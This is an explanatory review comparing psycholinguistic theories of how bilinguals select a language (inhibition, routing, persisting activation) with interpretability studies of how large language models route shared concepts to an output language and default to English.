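Evidence that the other language is active is an objection to the strict form. Costa and colleagues answer that much of this evidence comes from experiments that present words in that language. They also suggest that activation could flow backwards from sounds to words. Someone preparing to say "guitar" activates its sounds, and these could activate the Spanish "guitarra" even if the meaning never did. If so, a non-target word could be active without ever having been a candidate for expressing the message.

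La Heij also argued, according to Samuel, that Meuter and Allport's unequal switch costs need not be due to inhibition. A language cue doesn't produce an after-effect by itself, but words in the weaker language need more activation from the message, and some of that extra activation could last into the next trial. Supporters of Green's view can also respond to La Heij by accepting the language cue and keeping inhibition, as Green and Abutalebi did. The dispute is then about whether the cue is enough on its own. La Heij's account is simpler, and the case for adding inhibition rests largely on the after-effects.

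### Rejecting an answer that comes too soon

The meta-analysis *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects* notes that inhibition is still the usual explanation of unequal switch costs. Finkbeiner, Almeida, Janssen and Caramazza proposed in 2006 that the unequal costs come from how people check their answers. On this view, speakers prepare a response in each language for a digit they have to name in both, then accept whichever response meets the current criterion, such as "it must be Spanish".

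Suppose, with invented figures, that changing the criterion takes 500 milliseconds. When a Spanish speaker switches from English back to Spanish, the Spanish word is ready after 450 milliseconds. The criterion is still set to English, so the speaker rejects the correct word and has to produce it again. When the speaker switches to English, the word is ready after 550 milliseconds, by which time the criterion has changed. Returning to the stronger language causes a longer delay because its words are ready too early, even though nothing has suppressed them.

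This is neither suppression nor routing. Words from both languages get as far as being possible answers, and the speaker throws one away.

Finkbeiner's group tested the idea by mixing digits, which participants named in both languages, with pictures, which they named only in their first. A picture allowed only one response, so participants did not need to change the criterion. Returning to the first language slowed digit naming, as usual, but not picture naming. If using the second language on the previous trial had suppressed the whole first language, picture naming should have slowed too.

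However, the evidence from pictures is weak. Going from a digit to a picture also changes the kind of task, and Zhu and Sowman argue that this hid the language switch cost. Reynolds and colleagues make the same criticism, and cite an experiment by Macizo and colleagues in which people read words aloud. Each word belonged to only one language and so had only one correct response, but switch costs were still unequal. Reynolds and colleagues also ran experiments with digits and number words, and concluded that at least some of the asymmetry arises within the language system.

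Another of Finkbeiner's findings is harder to dismiss. Samuel reports that the group ran an English-only version in which people switched between quick, easy words such as "dog" and slower ones such as "puppy". The switch cost was larger for the easy words. Suppressing a language can't explain this, because people used only one. They might have suppressed "dog" in order to say "puppy", but in that case unequal switch costs between languages may simply result from alternating between easy and hard responses.

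### Activation left over from the last word

Philipp and colleagues considered whether the language a speaker has just used stays active. *Effects of Naming Language and Switch Predictability on Switch Costs* traces this idea to research on task switching and describes how leftover activation could produce a switch cost, either by interfering when the speaker changes language or by helping when the speaker stays in the same one.

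To explain why returning to Spanish causes a larger delay, one has to assume that naming something in English, the weaker language, requires more activation and leaves more behind. Suppose it leaves 2 units on English, while naming something in Spanish leaves half a unit on Spanish. If leftover activation only interferes, a speaker has to overcome 2 units to return to Spanish but half a unit to return to English. The delay would then be larger for Spanish without any inhibition.

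But the asymmetry disappears if each unit of leftover activation helps people stay in the same language as much as it hinders switching. For Spanish, 2 units hinder the switch trial and half a unit helps the stay trial, a difference of 2.5. For English, half a unit hinders the switch trial and 2 units help the stay trial, which is again a difference of 2.5. The explanation therefore works only if interference matters more than help, a gap similar to the one Filippi and colleagues found in the argument from inhibition.

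Verhoef, Roelofs and Chwilla instead attributed unequal switch costs to unusually fast responses when people stay in their dominant language. *Language control in bilingual language comprehension* (Wang, 2015) describes their experiment with unbalanced Dutch-English speakers, whose switch costs were unequal when the cue gave them little time to prepare and equal when it gave them more. Extra time helped on every kind of trial except staying in Dutch, presumably because English wasn't interfering on those trials. On this view, the cost of switching into Dutch looks large at short intervals because it is measured against these fast trials.

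Proponents of inhibition have two good replies. First, in reversed dominance, people are slower in their stronger language even on stay trials, which fits poorly with a special advantage for staying in that language. Second, in Philipp and Koch's work with three languages, people found it harder to return to a language they had recently left. If only activation persisted, returning should have been easier. Leftover activation may still contribute to ordinary switch costs, but it can't be the only after-effect.

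An explanation can also combine boosting with inhibition. *Switch Costs Occur at Lemma Stage When Bilinguals Name Digits* reports that the brain's electrical response differed between switch and stay trials 350 to 500 milliseconds after the language cue, but only when people were naming in their first language. The proposed reason is that speakers prepare words in their weaker language in advance, which is boosting, and then need effort to control those words when the cue calls for the first language, which might well be inhibition.

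Persisting activation is a theory about what remains after a speaker makes a choice, not how the speaker makes it. It fits best with routing, in which the speaker reaches the weaker language by activating it more strongly.

### Language nodes in reading

Researchers who study reading first explained word recognition through inhibition, then abandoned part of that explanation. In the Bilingual Interactive Activation (BIA) model, a printed word activates similar-looking words in both languages. Each of these words activates the node for its language, which inhibits words in the other language, until one word is active enough for the reader to recognise it.

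*Bilingual Language Switching* (Mosca and de Bot, 2017) explains why BIA leads to the opposite prediction from Green's model. In Green's model, the amount of inhibition depends on the strength of the language being suppressed, whereas in BIA it depends on the strength of the node doing the suppressing. For a native Dutch speaker, Dutch words are more active to begin with, so the Dutch node is stronger and inhibits English more than the English node inhibits Dutch. Switching into English, the weaker language, should therefore be harder than switching into Dutch.

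The nodes in BIA recorded the language of a word and also carried the influence of context on how active each language was. In Dijkstra and van Heuven's revised model, BIA+, the nodes only record a word's language, and a separate system of task schemas handles the demands of the situation. One reason for the change is that these models make a word's language available relatively late, as Wang notes. By then the reader has largely identified the word, so there is little point in using its language to shut out competitors. BIA+ shows that a system can label words by language without using the labels to suppress anything, though it is not a routing theory, because a reader doesn't have to choose an output language.

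Wang doubts that this is enough even for reading. When 25 Chinese-dominant and 25 English-dominant students in Singapore read sentences that mixed the two languages, switching slowed them in both directions. Chinese characters look so unlike English letters that a reader can tell the language before recognising the word, so a late label should have been unnecessary. Part of the slowdown was separate from word difficulty and did not depend on which language was dominant, and Wang attributes that part to inhibition from outside the vocabulary.

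Mosca and de Bot compared reading with speaking in the same 32 Dutch students, who were advanced speakers of English. When the students decided whether strings of letters were real words, the results followed Green's rule, with more inhibition of the stronger language, and contradicted BIA. When they named pictures, the kind of task people usually apply Green's model to, inhibition did not depend on which language was stronger. Mosca and de Bot suggest that the students unconsciously favoured English, their weaker language, when they spoke.

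## Language models route a shared meaning to one language

A language model that routes a shared meaning to one language would work much like a speaker in La Heij's account, whose message specifies both a meaning and a language. The model would represent the meaning in a form common to all its languages, represent the output language separately, and combine the two shortly before producing a word. Researchers can test this by replacing one representation and leaving the other unchanged. Replacing the meaning should produce a different word in the same language, and replacing the language should produce a translation of the original word.

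A model with a shared meaning and a separate language signal could still select its output language by suppression, using the signal to suppress words in other languages. The case for routing therefore needs evidence both that meaning and language are separate and that the language signal promotes words in the target language.

### Three swaps in one sentence

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the answer has to come next. The paper divides the computation into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand (smallness) and a language.

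Early features represent small size at the word "small", "petit" or "小". Other early features respond to the language of the text at the quotation mark. For example, one might respond to opening quotation marks in French text, and another to the beginning of a French document. In the middle layers, antonym features become active at the quotation mark, and features for largeness that all three languages share replace those for smallness. The largeness and language features together activate an output feature, such as one that promotes the Chinese word for "big".

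Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 affected the answer enough to stay in all three graphs after pruning, so the model seems to rely on the shared features to different degrees in different languages.

To check the graphs, the researchers changed one part at a time in the original model.

| Part | Location of the original features | Replacement | Answer |
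|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, at the quotation mark | Synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early layers, on the word for "small" | Features for heat | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, at the quotation mark | Another language's detection features | The opposite of "small" in that other language |

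The synonym and heat features came from English prompts. If they also encoded English, they should have shifted the French and Chinese answers towards English, but the answers stayed in the language of the prompt. This is good evidence that the model represents the operation and the operand separately from the language.

The synonym swap changed the answer only when the new features reached about four times their normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues set them to six times. The model may not behave normally at such high levels. But the threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if they use the same component.

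The language swap is the most direct evidence about routing. The researchers changed only early features, and the later layers then produced the right word in the new language, so the language of the later layers' output must depend on earlier layers. However, the swap removed one language's features and added another's at the same time, so it doesn't show whether the removed features only promoted their own language or also suppressed others.

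It is also unclear how typical this circuit is. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The circuit may also depend on the quotation mark in the prompt. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, by Harrasse and colleagues, describes similar early features that indicate the output language after a quotation mark but were not consistently present elsewhere.

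### Attention and inactive features

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed and leave out inactive features, and both omissions affect their account of the antonym circuit. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the antonym features seem to act on the features for largeness by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph cannot represent.

A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt with a method for explaining attention. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the vector *x* at the position doing the attending and the vector *y* at the position it might attend to:

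score = *x*ᵀ*Wy*,

where *W* is a matrix belonging to the head. If a sparse autoencoder expresses *x* as the sum of *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ and *y* as the sum of *b*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *a* and *b* are activities and *u* and *v* are feature directions, the score becomes

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ(*u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ).

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. For example, an "opposite" feature at the quotation mark and an "adjective" feature on "petit" might produce a large positive term.

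Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of attention heads changes the meaning from small to large, and that "opposite" features help direct their attention. This supplies the missing step in the account of how the model computes meaning. When they turned those features down, the model stopped producing the opposite and began to predict "petit" itself and French words of similar meaning, such as "peu" and "faible". This is another case in which an intervention changed the meaning of the output without changing its language.

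Inactive features are a harder problem. The graphs contain positive connections from language features to output features, so routing is at least part of the mechanism, but complete suppression alongside it would not show up. Even with attention included, Kamath and colleagues have to look for inhibitory effects by hand. (The English graph does contain some visible inhibition, which bears on whether English is the default.)

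Experiments that copy whole vectors or the whole output of an attention head avoid part of this problem, because they don't depend on a list of active features. Several groups have used them to look for the same division between meaning and language.

### A shared space in the middle layers

Lindsey and colleagues also measured how much languages share features outside the antonym circuit. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. They then compared this with the same measure for unrelated paragraphs.

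Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle overlapped more between languages. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, and since these pairs don't share a script, similar spelling can't explain all of the overlap.

The shared space may be an English space, since English dominates the training data of most models. Harrasse and colleagues tested this by training models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the share of English from 90% to 20%, the latter being an equal share for each of the five languages. The larger models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

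They scored each transcoder feature by how evenly its activity was spread across languages. If *p*ₗ is the fraction of the feature's active text samples that are in language *l*, the score is the entropy

*H* = −Σₗ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ,

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature active only on French scores 0, and one equally active on all five languages scores 1. A feature active equally on French and German, and on nothing else, scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

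In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. The researchers then trained a model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its scores rose and fell in the same way, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A shared space can therefore form without English or any other dominant language.

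The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, but not in the 4-layer models, where every layer had a similar score. Perhaps a model needs a certain number of layers to separate meaning from language, though the 4-layer models were also trained on different data, namely simple stories.

A high score means that a feature is active in several languages, but it may not do the same job in each. The circuits are better evidence of a shared function. Harrasse and colleagues found multilingual clusters of features in the middle layers for several kinds of sentence, although the circuits for determiners, words like "the", were largely specific to one language. *The Same but Different*, a comparison of English and Chinese, found that models use the same circuit in both languages when the grammatical process is the same.

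### Late features that set the output language

A model that represents meaning in a space shared across languages still has to turn that meaning into one language. In the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, the last layers contain a few features that are active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in one language and don't seem to represent any particular word. Adding up the contributions of early-layer features and the tokens themselves predicts how active these features are, so information about the language appears to pass from the early layers to the late ones.

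To test whether these late features control the output, the researchers set one language's features to zero and added another's, using activity levels recorded on translated prompts. The token for the answer in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but it usually reached the top only when the researchers changed additional features or tried a range of intervention strengths. The late features therefore influence the output language but don't fully determine it.

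The measure is also a weak way to tell routing from suppression, because either could raise a word's rank. Separating the two would again require looking at tokens that belong to no language.

Fine-tuning (training a finished model further) offers a more direct clue. Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a language it handled poorly (Arabic, Chinese or German) and looked at which features changed. The largest changes were in the late layers, where the most-changed features raised the probability of words in the language the model was learning. We would expect this if a model improves in German by strengthening its route to German. But training could also weaken other languages' influence on the output, and the researchers report that it affected features for other languages. The result therefore favours routing but doesn't rule out suppression.

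### Patching the concept and the language separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) separated meaning from language without using features. They gave Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model with 32 layers, prompts containing five translated words and a sixth to translate. One prompt might be for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and another for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the vector at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

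| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the early layers, copying the vector did not change the answer. From layer 12, the copied vector carried the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book. Attention later brought in the concept from the second prompt, so the model answered "limone" (Italian for "lemon"), which neither prompt had asked for. From about layer 17, the vector carried both the instruction and the concept of a book.

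The researchers could also change only the concept by copying vectors at the position of the word to be translated. The model then output the Chinese word for "book" if the copying began at layer 15 or earlier.

In this task, the model selects the output language before the concept reaches the position where the model produces its answer. This resembles La Heij's proposal that speakers choose a language before they find a word, but the order may not hold for other tasks. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

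These results leave two possibilities. The model might translate from a concept that all languages share, using one output route for each language. Or it might represent "the German word for book" as a single unit and have a separate mechanism for translating each language into each of the others. Ten languages would require 10 routes in the first case and 90 mechanisms in the second.

To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues took the vectors for the same concept from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged them. If each vector is the sum of a concept part *c* and a language part *l*ᵢ, the average of *k* vectors is

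*c* + (1/*k*) Σᵢ *l*ᵢ.

Averaging keeps the concept part in full and mixes the language parts together. If concept and language are inseparable, the model should be unable to translate the average.

The model translated the average into Chinese even better than a single vector. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not improve translation, so the benefit came from mixing languages. The other models tested this way also improved, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual. In another test, the definitions that models wrote from averaged vectors were at least as good as those they wrote from an ordinary prompt.

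This is strong evidence for a shared concept, at least for the simple words in the experiment. Dumas and colleagues did not test words that lack an equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", roughly the feeling of being alone in the woods. That concept might be harder to separate from German in a model.

### Language heads and translation heads

Some attention heads must carry information about the output language to the position where the model will answer. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for these heads in models translating whole sentences. They studied translation in both directions between English and ten other languages, using models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama families.

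A normal prompt contained five sentences with their translations, followed by a new sentence. It had no instruction, so the model had to infer the task and the output language from the examples. The researchers corrupted this prompt in two ways. One version gave correct translations in a mixture of wrong languages, which removed the information about the target language. The other replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language, so the paired sentences no longer shared a meaning.

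They then ran the model on a spoiled prompt and replaced the output of one head with its average output on normal prompts. The head's importance was the resulting change in the log probability of the correct next token *y*:

Δ = log *p*(*y* | spoiled prompt, head replaced) − log *p*(*y* | spoiled prompt).

Lasnier and colleagues call heads that carry the target language "language heads" and heads that carry the task of preserving meaning "translation heads". Language heads should have a large Δ on the first kind of spoiled prompt, and translation heads should have a large Δ on the second.

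Only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in all 20 directions. The two groups were mostly different. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads for each job had a Jaccard index of 0.13, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. This means that about 23% of the heads in each set were also in the other. Two random sets of this size would share about 5%, so the separation is considerable but incomplete.

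The researchers tested whether these heads were enough to produce a translation. They gave the model a sentence with no examples or instruction, and added the average outputs of about 1% of heads from each group while it generated. The model then translated about as well as one given explicit instructions. Steering only one group worked poorly, so the model needs both signals.

A language signal from one translation direction also worked with a meaning signal from another, with little loss of quality. The main exception was Wolof, a West African language that the models handle badly. This fits routing well, because the instruction to preserve the meaning doesn't seem to depend on the target language.

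Switching heads off had the expected effects when models translated out of English. Without 1% of its language heads, Gemma 3 12B switched between several languages within a sentence. Without its translation heads, it often repeated the source text or translated badly. When translating into English, the model kept producing English whichever group was off, which suggests that English is its default.

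The mixture of languages is hard to interpret because a model might drift between languages after losing either the signal that promotes one of them or the signal that suppresses the others. To see what a language head contributes, Lasnier and colleagues took the average output of the top language head in Gemma 3 4B and converted it directly into token scores. For translation into French, the highest-scoring tokens included "French", "à", "pour" and "Québec". For Swahili they included "Tanzania" and "Kenya", and for Portuguese "Brazilian" and "soccer".

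So the head's output promotes the target language and things people associate with it, which supports routing. However, the list covers only the highest-scoring tokens. Suppressed tokens would be among the lowest-scoring, and a head could promote some tokens while suppressing others.

Language models seem to use many of the same heads for different output languages, rather than choosing French by switching on separate French heads and switching off the rest. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared models reading the same passage in English and in a second language (French, German, Italian or Spanish), and looked for heads whose output made a continuation in the second language more likely. In the 8-billion-parameter model, any two of these second languages shared 5 to 8 of their ten most important heads (a Jaccard index of 0.33 to 0.67,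 compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance).

The same heads therefore serve several target languages, but the content of the signal they send differs by language. All four languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, which might make the overlap larger than it would be for French and Chinese. However, *Translation Heads* also found largely the same heads across translation directions, including those involving Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese.

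### From a concept to a word

Translation prompts always contain text in some language, and that language could influence the results. Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, avoided this by taking the concept from a picture. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that accepts images and text, and asked it questions such as "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French and Chinese. It always answered correctly and in the right language.

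A group of 32 heads reads the relevant part of the image. When the researchers copied these heads' outputs from a run with a different image and language, the model named the shape from the other image in 82% of cases, but it never changed language. The concept wasn't entirely language-neutral, though, because when the heads' output was converted into token scores, it always favoured the shape's English or Chinese name, even when the question was in French or German.

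Gandikota and colleagues then searched for heads with the reverse effect and found 16 language heads. Copying the outputs of these heads changed the language but never the shape. To find out which later components turned the copied outputs into a word, they repeated the copying while holding some of those components at their original values. If the language still changed, the components they held were not needed.

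| Intervention | Language changed |
|---|---|
| Copy the 16 language heads | 95.3% |
| Copy 16 random heads | 0.0% |
| Copy the language heads, hold the last 3 feed-forward layers | 0.9% |
| Copy the language heads, hold the 5 feed-forward layers before those | 10.7% |
| Copy the language heads, hold the other heads in the last 3 layers | 91.3% |

Copying the language heads from a run in the same language, as a further control, never changed the answer. The late feed-forward layers are essential, while the other late heads hardly matter. Holding either group of feed-forward layers fixed blocked most of the effect, so the model probably forms the word over several layers.

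With a larger set of drawn objects, whose names are often several tokens long, copying the language heads changed the language in 87.6% of cases and never changed the object.

If the late layers convert concepts into words, they should also convert a concept that didn't come from the picture. To test this, the researchers took a new English noun and added its direction in the model's vocabulary at layer 26 of 36, while the model processed a question in German, French or Chinese. The model produced the noun in the language of the question in 74.6% of cases and in English in 4.6%. When they added the same direction after the language heads had acted, the model produced the English word in 69.2% of cases and the translation in 3.8%.

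This is some of the best evidence for routing. The same vector worked as a concept at one depth and as an English word at another, as one would expect if the layers in between translate whatever reaches them. The result also counts against strong suppression. If a German question strongly suppressed every English word until the end, adding an English noun late should not have made the model output it so often. But the researchers chose how strongly to add the noun, and a large enough addition could overcome moderate suppression.

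A single vector can also carry the language signal, but the signal transfers less reliably for some languages than for others. Gandikota and colleagues subtracted the language heads' average output in English from their average output in another language and added the difference to English runs. On prompts with no image, this switched the answer to Chinese in every case, to French in 65% and to German in 60%. A vector made from the drawn objects also worked every time for Chinese, but it worked in only 7% of cases for German and never for French.

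The model can also produce Chinese answers without the 16 heads. When their outputs were set to zero, German and French answers nearly always fell back to English, but Chinese answers stayed Chinese. Switching off another 64 heads as well turned 90% of the Chinese answers into English, although switching off those 64 alone had no effect. Information about Chinese was already present in the early layers, and the second group of heads and the late feed-forward layers could use it without the first group. An ablation can therefore make a component look unimportant when the model has another way to get the same information.

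Concept and language were much less separate in the smallest model of the family. Copying the language heads changed only the language in 93% of cases in the 4-billion-parameter model, similar to the 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 24% of cases in the 2-billion-parameter model. In another 56% of cases, the smallest model copied both the shape and the language of the word from the other run.

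## Language models override a default language

When Gandikota and colleagues switched off 16 language heads, German and French answers nearly always became English. Routing explains why the model stopped answering in German, but not why it switched to English rather than to Chinese or a mixture of languages. A natural explanation is that the model defaults to English and the language heads normally override that default. On this view, a model has to overcome a favoured language whenever it produces another one, much as Green's Spanish speaker has to overcome "perro" to say "dog".

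Saying that language models override a default language implies both that they have one and that they suppress it to produce another. Most of the evidence supports the first claim but does not settle the second.

### English words in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in 2020. Normally a model multiplies only the vector from its last layer by an output matrix *U* to get the logits. Vectors have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can do the same with the vector *h*ⱼ from an earlier layer *j*:

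logits at layer *j* = *Uh*ⱼ,

after the rescaling that the final vector also goes through. Because each layer adds to a running total, the result shows roughly which word the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and asked for the Chinese for "fleur". Llama 2 correctly answered "花", but the logit lens ranked "flower" first in the middle layers, even though the prompt contained no English.

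Wendler and colleagues found the same pattern with 139 Chinese words, and with German, French and Russian. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the first 40 gave no clear word, the next 30 favoured the English word and the last 10 favoured the Chinese one. A fill-in-the-blank task gave similar results. Even when the model only had to repeat a German, French or Russian word, the English word usually appeared first, though less clearly. When it repeated a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together. Tokenization may explain part of this difference, since every Chinese word in the test was a single token but only 13% of the Russian words were.

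Wendler and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 works with concepts rather than English words, but that its concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. They rejected the idea that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back, because most of what the middle-layer vectors contain has little to do with the next word. They measured how closely the vectors align with the output vectors of words, on a scale where a typical word scores 100%. The middle layers scored about 20%, and the score rose to 30% as the output changed to Chinese. The logit lens can't detect the rest of what the vectors contain.

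The falling probability of "flower" in the last layers could mean that the model suppresses the word, but it would also fall if only the logit of "花" rose. Wendler and colleagues' result doesn't distinguish these explanations, because they tracked the two words' probabilities without comparing their logits with those of tokens that belong to no language. Their result is therefore evidence for a default language but not for suppression.

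### Which words and models show the bias

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the logit lens to whole sentences. They had each of four models write 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the model's layers. As Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil". No English equivalent appeared before "du" or "le".

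Across all Mandarin words, the English equivalent appeared for 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which had the widest range of training languages. Schut and colleagues call this "routing through English". However, the meaning passes close to the words of a non-target language before it reaches the target language, so this is not routing in the sense used in this report.

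Overriding may explain "lac" but not "du". If no English word is leading when the model writes "du", the model has nothing to override, and something else must be keeping the grammar French. However, an English competitor might not have shown up in the logit lens, since "du" has no one-word English equivalent.

Two further tests don't rely on the logit lens. In the first, Schut and colleagues steered models towards a topic, such as animals, with vectors made from sentences in various languages. Vectors made from English sentences worked best, even when the prompt and output were in another language. If the models' concepts were equally close to every language, the language of the sentences should have made little difference.

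In the second test, they blended the vectors for a fact, such as the capital of Canada, in two languages. The answer was generally as accurate as expected from the results for each language separately, but Llama 3.1 70B was more likely to give it in English than in German. This is closer to a direct test of a default, because the blend gave the model evidence for both languages.

The bias depends on a model's training and size. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared an English-dominated model with models trained further in a second language and models trained from scratch on a mixture with less English. Training that was less centred on English produced different intermediate languages. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports that larger models tend to work closer to the language of the question, while smaller ones stay in a shared space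 that is closest to English. When the larger models left that space, their answers became less accurate and less consistent between languages.

Some languages also stay further from English than others. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes how Llama 3 8B's vectors for five languages move towards a shared, English-centred region in the middle layers, though Japanese and Korean never fully reach it.

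The language in a model's middle layers does not always predict its output language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of the reasoning that models write before they answer. Two models adapted to Japanese, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, had similar readings through most of their layers. In the last few layers, Swallow's readings shifted to English, while CAT-Thinking's shifted away from it.

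### Three readings of the same vectors

The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested this in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* by reading the same vectors in three ways, in up to 12 models and 27 languages.

| Method | How it assigns a language to a vector | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Converts the vector directly into words | Towards words with strong direct links to the output |
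| Tuned lens | First applies a learned correction that predicts the final layer's vector | Towards the language of the final answer |
| Clusters | Compares the vector with clusters of vectors from text in each language | Towards the language of the input |

The logit lens showed the most English, while the other two methods mostly showed the languages of the task. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because a correction trained to predict a Chinese answer could hide an earlier English stage.

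Some differences between models remained. When models translated between two languages other than English, English words competed strongly in Llama 2, less in Aya 23, and least in Apertus, a more multilingual model. Further training to follow instructions made little difference, although one might expect it to favour English.

Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right, because nobody knows the true internal language, if there is one. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that models think in English, but weaker evidence against an English default. The logit lens shows which words would be most likely if the model stopped at a given point, and a default is what the model produces when nothing leads it to use another language. A lens biased towards words with strong direct links to the output may be detecting the links that make English the default.

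### Double inhibition in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku's antonym circuit, the shared features for largeness often affect "large" or "big" directly, and more strongly than they affect the French or Chinese equivalents. Words in other languages depend more on intermediate features that promote a particular word in a particular language. If those features were inactive, the English word would usually have the highest logit, as when "large" has a logit of 6 and "grand" has 5.

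The features for an English quotation mark strengthen "large" mainly by inhibiting a feature that suppresses it. Their direct effect on the features that promote "large" is weak and mixed. One English quotation feature has its strongest negative connection to a feature we will call the Romance feature, which promotes the word for "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses it in other languages, especially English.

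| Path | Sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English quotation → Romance feature | − | Lowers the Romance feature |
| Romance feature → "large" | − | Lowers "large" |
| Romance feature → "grand" | + | Raises "grand" |
| English quotation → Romance feature → "large" | (−) × (−) = + | Raises "large" |
| English quotation → Romance feature → "grand" | (−) × (+) = − | Lowers "grand" |

In an example with invented numbers, the logits start at 6 for "large", 5 for "grand" and 4 for a line break. The Romance feature has an activity of 2 and weights of −1 onto "large" and +1 onto "grand", so the logits become 4, 7 and 4, and "grand" has a probability of 0.91. An English quotation feature with an activity of 1 and a weight of −2 onto the Romance feature then reduces the Romance feature's activity to 0. The logits return to 6, 5 and 4, and "large" leads with a probability of 0.67. The quotation feature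 has raised the logit for "large" by 2, although it has no direct connection to "large". In Claude the suppression is presumably partial, because a completely inactive feature would be missing from the graph.

This is suppression in the strict sense, since the negative weights lower activity that would otherwise be higher. It also fits the idea of a default, because the shared features already support "large". English text doesn't have to add much support and only has to suppress what inhibits the word.

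This arrangement differs from Green's model, in which a speaker needs the most inhibition when using the weaker language, and the inhibition falls on words in the stronger one. In the language model, the English quotation feature is active when the target is English, the favoured language, and it suppresses a feature that helps select words rather than suppressing a word directly. The nearest parallel in Green's model is the competition between schemas, which happens before any lemma is inhibited.

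The connection from the Romance feature to "large" is closer to Green's inhibition of lemmas. If the feature is active in a French prompt, it suppresses "large", a strong word in a non-target language, but it also boosts "grand". How much it suppresses "large" depends on the feature's own activity and the weight of the connection, not on how active "large" is. In this respect, the feature is more like a language node in the BIA model of reading than like one of Green's schemas, which inhibit stronger competitors more.

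The evidence for double inhibition comes from the graph of one English prompt, so it is unclear how common the pattern is. A good test would be to switch off the Romance feature while Claude reads the French prompt. If the feature normally suppresses English, "large" should become more likely relative to line breaks and digits, as well as relative to "grand".

A default language might also affect how many features a model devotes to each language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse and colleagues counted the late-layer features that are active on a large share of the tokens in one language. The dominant language had fewer of these features than other languages, both in the models they trained and in Llama. They suggest that English needs fewer because the model produces it by default. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for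 it is indirect. English might instead rely on a few strong features, or on features it shares with other languages, which the count leaves out.

### Switching languages off one after another

If a model has a default language, removing the signal for another language should bring the default back. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested this in two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, by finding and removing the directions in their activations that separate languages. The models then reverted to English whatever the language of the prompt.

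The result, obtained with a different method, agrees with what Gandikota and colleagues saw in German and French. However, removing a direction doesn't necessarily leave a neutral vector. If English lies near zero along that direction, the removal itself moves the model towards English.

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested what Llama 3.1 8B does when English is no longer available. They gave the model 70 questions in English and switched off the language-specific neurons of widely used languages, one language after another.

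| Neurons switched off | Languages that appeared instead |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian in a few cases |
| English and French | Mostly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Also Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
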